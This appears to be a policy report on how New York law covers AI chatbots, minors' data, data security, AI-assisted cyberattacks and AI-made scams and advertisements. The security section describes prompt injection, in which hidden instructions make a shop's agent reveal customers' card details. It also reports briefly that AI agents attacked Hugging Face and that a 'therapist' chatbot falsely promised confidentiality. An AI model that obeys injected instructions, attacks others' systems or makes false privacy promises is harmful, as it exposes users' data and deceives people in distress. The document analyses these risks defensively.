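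Most of the evidence that chatbots benefit teenagers comes from teenagers' own accounts. In the Reddit posts, they described comfort, a place to explore identity and practice for real relationships, but also dependence and trouble at school. People who post about their companions are not typical users, so the balance between good and bad experiences could be quite different for teenagers in general.

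The minors' law leaves some of this help in place. A chatbot can still respond when a girl writes that she has no friends, and it can suggest someone to talk to. But she loses a companion that remembers her and asks how she is. If she is already attached to one, losing it suddenly could hurt. De Freitas and colleagues noted that users reported reactions similar to grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. Operators could soften the loss by warning teenagers in advance and telling them where else to find support.

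### How well does the evidence support each rule?

The ratings below concern evidence of harm to users, especially minors. A rule with a low rating may still be justified, because a precaution that has little downside needs less evidence than one that takes away something useful. The restriction on memory has the weakest case by that standard.

| Behaviour | Evidence of harm | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
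| Failing to refer suicidal users to help | Well supported | Companion apps often fail to do it, and the danger is obvious, though the best response after a refusal is unknown |
| Facilitating suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Well supported | Repeated audits have found it, including in 2026 products |
| Discouraging outside help | Mixed | Companion apps often take the place of professional care, but no trial above measured whether users then sought less help |
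| Flattery and sycophancy | Mixed | It affects adults' judgement in personal conflicts, but not in most other decisions tested |
| Emotional appeals to stay | Mixed | They were common in 2025 and prolong use, but lasting harm is unmeasured |
| Claiming human feelings or a relationship | Largely untested | Users do become attached, but a warmer, more human style did not change the effect of sycophantic advice |
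| Remembering personal matters | Largely untested | In the three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by a chatbot that had no memory of earlier chats |
| Unprompted emotional questions | Largely untested | They may deepen attachment, but they may also protect a suicidal user |
| Leaving out the "not human" reminder | Largely untested | Most users already know, and no trial above tested a recurring notice |

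## Which privacy powers does the unit have?

New York has no general consumer privacy law, so adults have few statutory rights over what they tell a chatbot. Nearly two dozen states had such a law by mid-2025, according to *The New York Child Data Protection Act*, a guide by the law firm MoFo. These laws usually let people see the data a business holds on them, demand its deletion and opt out of its sale. In December 2025, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) still hoped New York would join those states. New York appears not to have passed such a law since.

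For privacy cases, the ASSET unit will mostly have to rely on a statute about minors' data and the general ban on deceptive practices. State attorneys general can also enforce some federal laws, including the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and HIPAA, the health privacy law.

### The health-data bill that Hochul vetoed

HIPAA binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors, but not most apps. In January 2025 the legislature passed the New York Health Information Privacy Act, which would have extended similar protection to health data in apps, fitness trackers and other wearables, and banned its sale, but Governor Hochul vetoed it (Becker's Hospital Review, *New York governor vetoes health information privacy act*). A business would have had to wait at least 24 hours before asking for consent to collect the data (Bloomberg Government, *NY Gov. Hochul Vetoes Bill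 With Health-Data Privacy Restrictions*, 2025). The attorney general could have sought $15,000 per violation or 20% of the business's annual revenue from New York consumers, whichever was greater (MoFo, 2025). A company with $50 million in such revenue could have faced a $10 million penalty.

Hochul vetoed the bill on 19 December 2025. She called it well-intentioned but wrote that its broad definitions would leave businesses and non-profits unsure what it covered. Its sponsors, Krueger and Rosenthal, accused her of putting large technology companies ahead of New Yorkers (*Statement From Senator Liz Krueger And Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal On Governor's Veto*, 2025).

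The veto matters for chatbots because people disclose health information in ordinary conversations with them. An adult who asks about the side effects of an antidepressant has told the company something about her health, and no New York statute gives her general control over how the company uses or shares that information.

### The Child Data Protection Act

Minors have much stronger protection. The Child Data Protection Act, Article 39-FF of the General Business Law, took effect on 20 June 2025, according to New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' New York Child Data Protection Act Goes Into Effect* (2025). It covers websites, apps and connected devices, and protects users in New York in either of two situations:

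- the operator actually knows that the user is under 18;
- the service, or the part of it that the user is on, is "primarily directed to minors".

An operator must also treat a user as a minor if the user's phone or browser sends a signal to that effect.

In May 2025 the attorney general's office published guidance in which it interpreted "primarily directed to minors" more narrowly than COPPA's similar test for younger children (Inside Privacy's *New York Attorney General Issues Guidance* (2025)). A service can have many teenage users without meeting the test. Most general assistants probably don't meet it, so the Act's application to them depends on whether the company knows a particular user's age.

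The minors' chatbot law could change that. If an age check shows that a user is 15, the operator has actual knowledge of his age. The operator then has 30 days to delete the personal data it holds on him, except what it strictly needs for a permitted purpose or has his consent to keep.

For children aged 12 or younger, the Act applies COPPA, which generally requires a parent's consent. For users aged 13 to 17, New York State Senate's *Privacy protection by default* lists nine purposes for which an operator may process data without consent, if the processing is strictly necessary. They include providing a product the teenager requested, repairing technical errors and complying with the law. Internal business operations also count, but the Act excludes advertising, research and development, and prompting users to return to an app from this category. A companion app may therefore store a teenager's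 messages so that she can reread them, but it needs her consent to use them to write notifications that prompt her to return.

The teenager, rather than a parent, gives this consent. The operator must ask separately from any other transaction, state that she can refuse and keep using the service, and make refusal the most prominent option. If she refuses, the operator may not ask again for the following calendar year. Few teenagers are likely to agree under these conditions. Even after the operator learns that a user has turned 18, it needs informed consent before it processes the protected data.

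The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation, along with an injunction, restitution, damages and disgorgement, according to the bill text published by the New York State Senate. The Act mentions destroying unlawfully obtained data but, unlike the minors' chatbot law, does not mention destroying algorithms. A court can still grant any other relief it considers proper.

The office asked for comments on possible rules under the Act in August 2024, but final rules were still pending in July 2026. In the nonbinding guidance, the office says it will take operators' good-faith efforts into account until the rules are finished. There appears to be no public case under the Act.

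Another law for minors, the Safe by Design Act, will require default privacy and safety protections on online platforms from 1 January 2027. It was part of the state budget enacted in May 2026.

### How a broken promise becomes a privacy case

For adults' data, the office usually has to show that a company handled the data differently from what it told users, and argue that the difference would have mattered to a reasonable consumer. Privacy policies are public, but finding out what a company did with the data may require server records and contracts with other companies.

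An April 2025 settlement followed this pattern, with James obtaining $650,000 from Saturn Technologies, which ran a social calendar app for high school students. Saturn had told students that it checked school email addresses so that only a school's own students could join its community. The office found that Saturn did not check them at many schools.

The office can rely on federal law when it covers the data or the business. In 2023 NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital paid $300,000 after tracking tools on its website passed information about visitors' health to technology companies. That case relied on HIPAA, which would not apply to most chatbot companies that collected the same information. In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million, including $34 million to New York, to settle claims by the state and the Federal Trade Commission that YouTube had violated COPPA by collecting children's data.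 The office's August 2026 settlement with Meta, which James valued at up to $17.1 billion, concerned addictive and harmful social media use rather than privacy.

States with general privacy laws can act without showing that a company broke a promise. California settled with the games company Jam City for $1.4 million after alleging that 20 of its 21 apps had no setting for opting out of the sale or sharing of data (Inside Privacy's *California AG Announces $1.4 Million Settlement with Mobile App Gaming Developer*). In New York, omitting that setting for adult players would not by itself violate a privacy statute. Kentucky sued Character.AI's owner in January 2026 under both its consumer protection law and its general data privacy law, according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). New York could bring only the consumer protection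 claim on behalf of adults.

### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

Character.AI's bankruptcy raises the same question of broken promises. The company's privacy policy said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The company then offered its platform for sale together with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

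On 23 November 2026, James and 41 other attorneys general objected to the plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with "therapist" and "physician" characters, and each chat came with the user's profile and IP address. The buyer would also get a risk score for each user the company had flagged. The proposed terms did not require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's 48-page form of contract included none of the nine conditions for a sale that the states had set out in October.

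The promise in the privacy policy gives New York a plausible deception claim, though a weaker one if the policy also reserved a right to transfer data when the business changed ownership, as many do. A promise by a chatbot is harder to classify. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that when two consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company could argue that its characters are fictional and that no reasonable user takes their statements as company policy. But someone in distress who has chosen a "therapist" might well believe the promise, and the company built and ran the system that produced it.

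The Child Data Protection Act bans the sale of minors' data, but it would not have stopped this transfer because its definition of selling excludes data transferred as an asset in a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy. The buyer would still have to follow the Act's limits on processing the data.

Federal bankruptcy law offers another safeguard. If a company's policy barred the transfer of personal information, a judge can generally approve the sale only if an ombudsman has had a chance to review it and nobody has shown that it would break other laws. North Carolina's attorney general announced on 30 November that the court had ordered such a review in this case (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026)).

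The company has since made an important concession in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, which states that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Adults' chats will move with the platform so that adults can keep using their accounts, and the company denies that it is selling to a data buyer. The sale might still include the chats of teenagers who signed up as adults. It also covers the AI models, and Jones wants the court to pause until it knows whether the company trained them on data it had no right to use. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

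### Logs, training, memory and shared tools

The table shows how New York privacy law would apply to common uses of chat data. The middle column assumes that the operator knows the user's age.

| Use of the data | User aged 13 to 17 | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping chats about health or family | Strict necessity or informed consent | No general limit, but the company must keep its promises |
| Training a model on chats | Probably requires informed consent | No general limit, but the company must keep its promises |
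| Remembering personal matters across sessions | Strict necessity or informed consent, and later the memory rule in the minors' chatbot law | No general limit, but a false claim about deletion is deceptive |
| Passing data from a school tool to a model provider | Written agreement, plus state education law | Depends mainly on the contract and the school's promises |
| Passing data from a workplace tool to a model provider | Written agreement | No general limit; staff must receive notice of monitoring |

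Data about family matters creates an extra problem because it is also about someone else. If a 15-year-old writes about her mother's drinking, the Act restricts what the operator does with the daughter's data but gives the mother no protection of her own.

The Act probably affects training most, because an operator cannot treat research and development as part of its internal operations. The operator could argue that training serves a separate permitted purpose, maintaining the chatbot the teenager asked for, but the processing must be strictly necessary, and a chatbot can run without learning from any one teenager's messages. Removing names first may not help, because the Act counts "deidentification" as processing, which also needs a permitted purpose or consent.

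A company may generally train on adults' conversations unless it has told them otherwise. If it promised in 2025 not to train on chats, then changed its terms in 2026 and trained on the old chats, users who had confided in the chatbot under the first policy could not take back what they had told it. The office could allege deception. It could also argue that the company took unreasonable advantage of users' reliance on it, which is one of the new tests for abusive conduct.

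Memory across sessions is easier to justify if a teenager deliberately turns it on, since it is then part of a service she requested. The twelve-hour rule in the minors' chatbot law will restrict using what she disclosed, while the Child Data Protection Act also restricts storing it. For adults, the most likely case involves a "forget this" button that removes a memory from the screen but leaves it on the company's servers.

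A homework app may send every question to a model that another company runs. The app is the operator and the model company is its processor, which may use pupils' data only as the written agreement between them allows. If the model company used the homework to train models for its own purposes, it would probably have to comply as an operator itself. The State Education Department has the main responsibility for a separate education law that restricts what schools and their contractors do with pupils' data. SIIA (2024), a software trade group, asked the office to clarify how the Child Data Protection Act applies in schools, warning that the Act could otherwise restrict education. The concern is fair, since a school often chooses the software and the pupil never requests it.

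Employees have less protection. New York requires employers to give written notice if they monitor staff email or internet use, and the attorney general can seek $500 for a first violation and up to $3,000 for a third. That law does not limit what the employer then sends to a model provider.

### Do age checks create a new privacy risk?

Age checks protect minors by collecting information from everyone, including adults. Critics object that this creates a store of selfies and identity documents that hackers can steal, and recent leaks support their objection. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them in appeals about their age. In July 2025 the dating-advice app Tea leaked about 13,000 selfies and identity photos that women had submitted for verification. Tea had promised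 in its privacy policy to delete such pictures immediately after the check.

New York's rules address much of this risk on paper. The attorney general's final rules under the SAFE for Kids Act, released on 28 July 2026, set accuracy, reliability and privacy criteria for each method instead of prescribing one technology, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). Companies must collect as little data as possible, encrypt it, use it only for compliance and delete it promptly, with narrow exceptions (PRIVO, *New York’s SAFE for Kids Act*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 25 January 2027 (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, 2026). If the minors' chatbot law starts on 1 January as printed, its interim standard may have to cover the 24 days before then. That standard could matter for longer if NetChoice, a technology trade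 group, wins its suit to block the SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, 2026).

A deletion rule would have applied to Tea's old pictures, but Tea had ignored its promise to delete them. The rule works only if someone checks, and an outsider cannot see whether a company has deleted the data. A leak like Discord's is harder to prevent, because a company has to keep a disputed document at least until someone has reviewed it. Companies must also keep records of their methods, outcomes and test results for ten years, according to PRIVO. Totals would reveal little about individual users, but a record of each user's result would also need protection.

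The minors' chatbot law requires an age-check option that needs no ID or is anonymous, which could keep operators from collecting many identity documents. But face-based age estimates can be wrong by several years, so a 19-year-old may be mistaken for a minor and have to choose between showing a document and using the restricted chatbot.

Anonymity matters more for chatbots than for most websites. A leaked driving licence can lead to identity fraud, and if it is linked to two years of conversations about a marriage, it can also expose intimate details of the user's life. The case for age checks is therefore much stronger when an outside service confirms only that the user is an adult than when the chatbot company handles the document itself.

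The deletion rule also does not cover conversations. New York will require a chatbot company to delete the licence photo an adult submitted for an age check, but no general state law will require the company to delete her chats if she asks.

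## What can the unit do about weak security and AI-assisted attacks?

A company that keeps its users' chats has to protect at least some of what is in them. New York's main data-security law, the SHIELD Act of 2019, applies to any business that holds New Yorkers' private information in electronic form, though it does not mention AI. The law requires businesses to have reasonable safeguards (General Business Law section 899-bb) and to tell people about a breach (section 899-aa), and the attorney general enforces both requirements.

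### Which data the law protects

The definition of "private information" in New York State Senate's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025) is narrower than the phrase suggests. It covers information that identifies a person, combined with at least one of the following:

- a Social Security, driving licence or state identity card number;
- a bank account or card number that would give a thief access to the account;
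- biometric data used to confirm identity, such as a fingerprint or voice print;
- medical or health insurance information.

An email address or username with its password also counts. Encrypted data does not count unless the intruder obtained the key too.

This list covers only some of the sensitive information in chat logs. A named user's messages about her diabetes treatment are private information, but her messages about an affair are not, even though their leak might upset her more. The list has included medical and insurance information only since 21 March 2025, according to National Law Review. Before then, the Act would have covered very little of what people tell a chatbot.

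It is also unclear which conversations about health the new category covers. It includes a person's "mental or physical condition", followed by treatment or diagnosis "by a health care professional". The attorney general could argue that "by a health care professional" limits only treatment and diagnosis, so the Act protects a user who describes panic attacks but has never seen a doctor. A company would argue that it also limits "condition". The attorney general's reading seems more natural.

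### What counts as reasonable security

Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 899-BB* (Public.Law), a business complies with the Act if its security programme includes three kinds of reasonable safeguards. The Act does not require any particular technology. The last column gives examples for a chatbot company.

| Safeguards | Steps the law lists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Put someone in charge; identify foreseeable risks; train staff; choose capable suppliers and bind them by contract; adjust to new circumstances | Checking how the cloud host protects stored chats |
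| Technical | Assess risks in networks and software; detect, prevent and respond to attacks; test key controls regularly | Trying to trick the chatbot into revealing another user's data |
| Physical | Prevent intrusions; protect data while moving or destroying it; erase it within a reasonable time once the business no longer needs it | Wiping the chats of accounts that closed two years ago |

The duty to erase old data gives adults a little of the protection that New York's privacy laws lack. A company that keeps a user's medical details for years without a business reason may be breaking the law. But a company that trains models on old chats would say it still needs them.

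Small businesses need all three kinds of safeguard, but only to a degree that suits their size, their activities and the sensitivity of the data. A business is small if it has fewer than 50 employees, or revenue under $3 million in each of the last three years, or assets under $5 million. A start-up with 30 staff and two million users therefore qualifies, but it would need more than very basic security because its users' medical conversations are sensitive.

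A business without reasonable safeguards automatically violates section 349, the general ban on deceptive, unfair and abusive practices. The attorney general can seek an injunction and up to $5,000 per violation without waiting for a breach. Customers cannot sue under section 899-bb, though they can sue on other grounds.

### Thirty days to warn people

A business must notify affected New Yorkers without unreasonable delay, and within 30 days of discovering a breach. Governor Hochul signed this deadline into law on 24 December 2024. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the amendment also removed a provision that let businesses delay notice while they worked out the scope of a breach and repaired their systems, so now only the needs of law enforcement can justify a delay.

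The deadline could be difficult for a chatbot company to meet. If it learns on 1 March that an intruder has opened a database of ten million conversations, it has until 31 March to find out which conversations contain medical details or card numbers, and whose they are. It would probably have to search the conversations with software or notify everyone. It cannot avoid the duty to notify by showing that the intruder copied nothing, because unauthorised access is enough to trigger it.

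The business must also notify the attorney general, the state police and the Department of State. If it stores the data for another company, it must tell that company immediately, and within 30 days at the latest.

If a company knowingly or recklessly fails to notify people, a court can impose a penalty of $5,000 or up to $20 per missed notice, whichever is greater. The per-notice penalty is capped at $250,000, which a company would reach with 12,500 missed notices at $20 each. That is a small amount for a large AI company. The court can also award people compensation for losses they suffered because they weren't notified, which could cost the company much more.

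### Three ways an AI system can leak data

No court appears to have decided what the Act requires of an AI system, but the statute's list of safeguards and the faults the office has pursued in other cases give a fairly good idea.

Suppose a chatbot provider moves its conversations to a new database and leaves it open to the internet without a password. This is an ordinary security failure, and the provider would have little defence. Reasonable care would probably include encryption, multifactor login for staff (a password plus a second proof, such as a code on a phone), regular scans for exposed databases, and an alert when someone copies many chats. The provider would also need access logs to tell whether a stranger had opened the database and whom to notify.

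AI agents create a newer risk. A shop might give one access to its whole customer database to answer questions about deliveries. A fraudster could then send it a message with hidden instructions that make it reveal other customers' card details. Developers have found no complete defence against this trick, called prompt injection, so telling the agent to keep secrets is not enough. The shop should limit the agent to the logged-in customer's records, block its access to card numbers, log what it opens, and test it with hostile messages. If nobody exploited the agent's excessive access, the shop would probably have no breach to report, but it could still be violating section 899-bb.

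Staff can also cause a leak by pasting records into an outside tool. Say a clerk at a car dealership puts the names and driving licence numbers of 800 customers into a free chatbot to sort them. The dealership has no contract requiring the chatbot company to protect the data, although the Act calls for one with any service provider. Reasonable care would mean offering staff an approved tool under contract, training them to use it, and blocking the obvious alternatives. A ban in the staff handbook would look like a weak safeguard if managers knew everyone ignored it.

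The dealership might not have to notify its customers. The Act makes an exception for an inadvertent disclosure by someone authorised to see the data, if the business reasonably concludes that misuse or financial harm is unlikely. The dealership must keep a written record of that conclusion for five years and, because more than 500 New Yorkers are involved, send it to the attorney general within ten days. But the clerk pasted the records on purpose, so the attorney general's office could dispute that the disclosure was inadvertent.

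### What the office has obtained in settlements

James's recent settlements mostly concern basic security failures. On 6 November 2026, New York and three other states settled with Perry Johnson & Associates, a health information company, over a 2023 breach. Ledda (2026) reported in *Company that failed to protect medical data agrees to $300,000 penalty* that hackers logged in with an employee's credentials, and that the company did not require multifactor login for remote access. The hackers reached the files of 13.3 million people, 4.2 million of them New Yorkers. The company's software recorded the intrusion but was not set up to alert anyone, so the company found out two months later, when the hackers contacted it.

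The company and its affiliates agreed to pay $300,000, at least $100,000 of it to New York. They must introduce multifactor login, maintain a plan for responding to incidents and assess their risks every year. If they break the agreement, they owe the states another $9.7 million.

Three weeks earlier, James and Connecticut's attorney general had settled with Boston Children's Health Physicians (BCHP), a group of paediatric practices, and its IT contractor XTIUM. About 825,000 New Yorkers were affected, according to *NY and CT get $2.7M settlement from health network BCHP* (Ledda, 2026). BCHP's security executives had known for at least two years that an archive of more than a million billing records was unencrypted. A 2023 audit had found that BCHP had no programme for assessing its security contractor. The companies must strengthen their security, and affected residents get fraud alert coverage.

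The hackers entered BCHP's network by abusing XTIUM's access to it, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Boston Children’s Health Physicians Pays $5.15M to Settle Data Breach Lawsuit*. An AI agent with broad access to a client's systems would create much the same danger. The two companies also agreed to pay $5.15 million to settle a class action, nearly twice what the states obtained.

The accounting firm Wojeski & Company agreed to pay $60,000 after taking more than a year to tell victims about a breach, according to MLex's *Wojeski & Company settles with New York AG over data breaches* (2025). The table also includes the genetic testing company 23andMe, which settled with more than 40 states in 2026, according to CNHI's *23andMe to pay $18M for failing to protect customers’ genetic data*.

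| Company | New Yorkers affected | Payment to New York | Payment per New Yorker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry Johnson & Associates | 4.2 million | At least $100,000 | About 2 cents |
| 23andMe | 305,245 | Over $705,000 | About $2.30 |
| BCHP and XTIUM | About 825,000 | $2.1 million | About $2.50 |
| Wojeski & Company | Over 4,700 | $60,000 | About $13 |

The payments bear little relation to the number of people affected. The states may have doubted that Perry Johnson could pay more, which would explain the large penalty held in reserve, but this is a guess. The SHIELD Act was probably not the only law behind the two health settlements, because HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, also applies to such companies.

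Failure to watch for intruders comes up repeatedly in New York's security cases. It was an issue in the case against the school software company Illuminate Education, which exposed the data of 1.7 million New York students, according to WXXI News' *NY, other states settle with educational tech firm over data breach* (2025). National Law Review's *New York Attorney General Reaches $500,000 Settlement* reported that the medical practice OrthopedicsNY had to set up monitoring for unusual activity as part of its settlement. An AI company that cannot see what its agents or staff access should expect the same criticism.

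No public settlement under the Act appears to concern an AI system. The closest matter is an investigation of OpenAI led by New York and California. ConsumerAffairs reports that James has subpoenaed documents on several subjects, including how the company handles consumer and health-related data.

### How AI has changed the threat

The best recent evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which on 24 November 2026 reported "a marked rise" in them since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers have taken software that security teams built to test their own networks and are running it with cheap AI models. The software works faster and searches more thoroughly than a human attacker, and it costs little to run at scale. Attackers reportedly used one such tool, Artex, against the European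 Commission in October.

These tools exploit old weaknesses. The NCSC wrote that basic good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But it added that a forgotten key or unprotected connection that once went unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". The tools are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, described such automated probing as the new normal for the internet.

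More capable models could make the problem worse. On 1 December the NCSC issued another warning after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no planted flaw. It advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to fix flaws within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Success on a test network does not show how well the models would do against a company with an alert security team.

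These warnings matter in New York because what counts as reasonable security depends on the threat. The SHIELD Act calls for businesses to identify foreseeable risks and adjust to "new circumstances". A company that took a month to fix a known flaw in a server open to the internet might have defended the delay in 2023, but it would struggle to do so in 2027, when the attorney general could cite many official warnings. British guidance does not bind anyone in New York, but it is good evidence of what a careful business should have known.

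A business can install security fixes only so quickly. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. A dental practice cannot install every fix within hours, and a rushed update can break its booking system. Reasonable care probably means first fixing the systems that strangers can reach.

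A company has a better defence if the attacker's AI found a flaw that nobody knew about, because the company could hardly have fixed it in time. But the attorney general could still ask why the intruder could reach every customer's records, or why nobody noticed the break-in for two months.

### Attacks by the model itself

The SHIELD Act protects data held by a business and does not regulate what an AI model does to other people's computers. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital, the Act applies to the hospital's security but does not require the model's developer to prevent the attack.

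In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. If the agents had reached New Yorkers' private information, Hugging Face would have had to notify those people and might have had to defend its own security, even though it was the victim, but the Act would not have made OpenAI responsible for the intrusion.

Other laws might apply. Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told the company to preserve its records and stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe. New York did not sign the letter. The RAISE Act's incident reports will cover only frontier developers, not developers of smaller models or criminals who misuse a model.

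### The Department of Financial Services

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises banks, insurers and other financial companies, and has its own cybersecurity regulation, Part 500. The attorney general's authority under the SHIELD Act covers businesses of every kind. Their authority overlaps when a financial company loses customers' data.

The SHIELD Act reduces the duplication. A company that is subject to Part 500 or HIPAA and complies with it also meets the Act's requirement for reasonable safeguards. But a company that falls short of Part 500 loses this protection, and the attorney general can act. In October 2025 James's office settled with eight car insurers after hackers used stolen data to commit fraud, Hoodline (2025) reported. Financial companies covered by Part 500 must also report a breach to both DFS and the attorney general. An early version of the 2024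 amendment seemed to require every business to notify DFS, but the legislature soon clarified which ones had to, according to LexBlog.

DFS has given more specific advice on AI than the attorney general has. On 21 May 2026 it sent the companies it regulates two letters, one on frontier AI models and the other on periods of heightened threat. The letters create no new legal requirements but signal that DFS expects concrete steps, according to Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues' *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). DFS recommends updating risk assessments and considering replacing outdated systems, according to Orrick's *NYDFS issues dual advisories on ‘frontier AI’ cybersecurity risks* (2026). It also suggests faster software updates, stricter checks on backups and phishing-resistant multifactor login, Hoodline (2026) reported.

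DFS does not regulate the data security of chatbot companies outside the financial sector. The ASSET unit could still cite the letters as a sign of what New York regulators consider sensible, though a small company could fairly reply that DFS wrote them for banks.

### Who enforces the baby monitor law?

Hochul signed a law on internet-connected baby monitors the same day as the minors' chatbot law. The bill text published by the New York State Senate assigns enforcement to local officials, including municipal consumer affairs offices, town attorneys and city lawyers, rather than to the attorney general. The local government keeps any penalties.

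The law takes effect 90 days after signing, on 26 January 2027. New baby monitors that send sound or video over the internet must have security features that keep strangers from listening or watching, and must come with a printed warning to use them. The law covers only devices marketed exclusively for monitoring a child, so it excludes a general security camera pointed at a cot. It also sets no minimum standard for the security features.

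The maximum penalty is $250 for a first violation and $500 for later ones. Anushka Salinas runs Nanit, which sells a baby monitor for about $300. She says in *How baby monitors became another battleground over kids and tech* (Hinchliffe, 2026) that the law could drive some cheap unbranded products off the market. That may depend on whether online shops stop listing them, because a town attorney will have trouble collecting $250 from an overseas manufacturer.

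The attorney general could still act against a large seller under older laws. Selling thousands of monitors without the required features would be repeated illegality under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, and advertising an insecure monitor as "secure" would be deceptive under section 349. If the maker also stored parents' passwords or card numbers carelessly, the SHIELD Act would apply to that data.

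## How does the law reach AI-made scams, advertisements and intimate images?

Different New York laws cover different kinds of AI-made content. The general ban on deceptive practices covers scams such as a fake celebrity promoting an investment, the Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act covers AI-made actors in advertisements, and criminal and civil rights laws cover intimate images. The attorney general can sue over scams and probably over unlabelled advertisements, but the laws on intimate images leave most cases to district attorneys and victims.

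### Fake celebrities who sell investments

After complaints from New Yorkers, the New York Attorney General's Office (2024) issued an alert about AI-made videos in which celebrities and business leaders seem to endorse fraudulent investments. In June 2024 a fake Elon Musk promoted a cryptocurrency scam for five hours on a YouTube livestream made to look like a Tesla conference. Audacy reported that the stream drew more than 30,000 viewers, though bots may have inflated the number, and that it stayed up until the news site Engadget alerted Google.

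The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) puts losses from all reported internet crime in 2025 above $20 billion. It was the first of these annual reports to count AI-related scams separately. People filed 22,364 complaints about these scams and lost $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that, about 7% of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams of all kinds. The FBI said its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. They probably are, because many victims cannot tell whether AI made the video that fooled them.

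The office could easily prove that a fake endorsement is deceptive, but it would have difficulty finding the scammer, who may have bought the advertisement from abroad under a false name. Once a victim responds, scammers often move the conversation to an encrypted service such as WhatsApp or Signal. A victim who pays in cryptocurrency has no bank that can reverse the transfer. Even if the office won a judgment, it might find no money or assets to collect.

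The office might therefore look at the companies whose services the scammer used. The platform that ran the advertisement is easy to find and can afford to pay, but Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. A platform has less protection for its own promises. If it falsely told users that it verified every financial advertiser, the attorney general could sue over that claim.

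Federal rules may eventually go further. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on whether its rule against impersonating governments and businesses should address platforms' role in promoting scams. It argued that ad-optimisation tools have helped scammers take billions while technology companies keep the revenue and avoid the risk, according to Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*. The proposal creates no duties yet, and a video faking a celebrity might fall outside the rule unless it claimed to come from a real company, as the Tesla one did.

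States have mostly relied on warnings and letters. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to Meta in 2025 urging it to adopt measures against investment scams. In April 2026 he was still warning the public about deepfake advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns Californians of Investment Scams* (2026).

Federal law generally requires a bank to refund a transfer that a thief made, but not one that a deceived customer made. A payment company faces more legal risk if it advertised its service as safe while ignoring reports of fraud. James brought a similar case in August 2025, when she sued the company behind the payment network Zelle, alleging that it had left out basic protections against scams.

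A company that sells voice-cloning software would have a good defence if it checked for the speaker's consent and a scammer got around the check. If it knowingly kept serving scammers, the office could call that an unfair practice, since victims cannot avoid the injury. The office would also have to prove that the scammer used that company's software, which may be impossible to tell from a recording.

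### AI-made actors in advertisements

The Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act requires sellers to say when a person in their advertisement is not real. Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that the duty applies even if nothing in the advertisement is false or misleading. For example, a shop that shows its real coats at their real prices on an AI-made model still has to disclose that the model is not real.

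The text published by the New York State Senate defines a *synthetic performer* as a digital creation, made with generative AI or another software algorithm, that is meant to look like a human performer but is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". That last condition excludes the fake Musk. An AI copy of a celebrity is usually more deceptive than an invented model, but the attorney general would have to challenge it under the older laws on deception and false advertising. The celebrity may also be able to sue over the use of their likeness.

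| Advertisement | Must the seller disclose? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Video of an AI-made woman modelling a coat | Yes | She looks human and is nobody in particular |
| Still picture of an AI-made man holding a drink | Probably | A posed picture may count as a "visual performance" |
| Radio advertisement with an AI-made voice | No | The Act exempts audio advertisements |
| Real actor whose speech AI translates into Spanish | No | The Act exempts translation if that is the only use of AI |
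| Trailer that shows a video game's own AI-made characters | No | The Act exempts promotion of expressive works if the work uses the performer in the same way |
| AI copy of a famous singer | No | The singer is recognisable |

The duty falls on anyone who deals in a product or service and produces or creates an advertisement for it. The disclosure must be conspicuous, but the Act does not specify its wording or size. Newspapers, television stations, streaming services and other media that only carry the advertisement are exempt.

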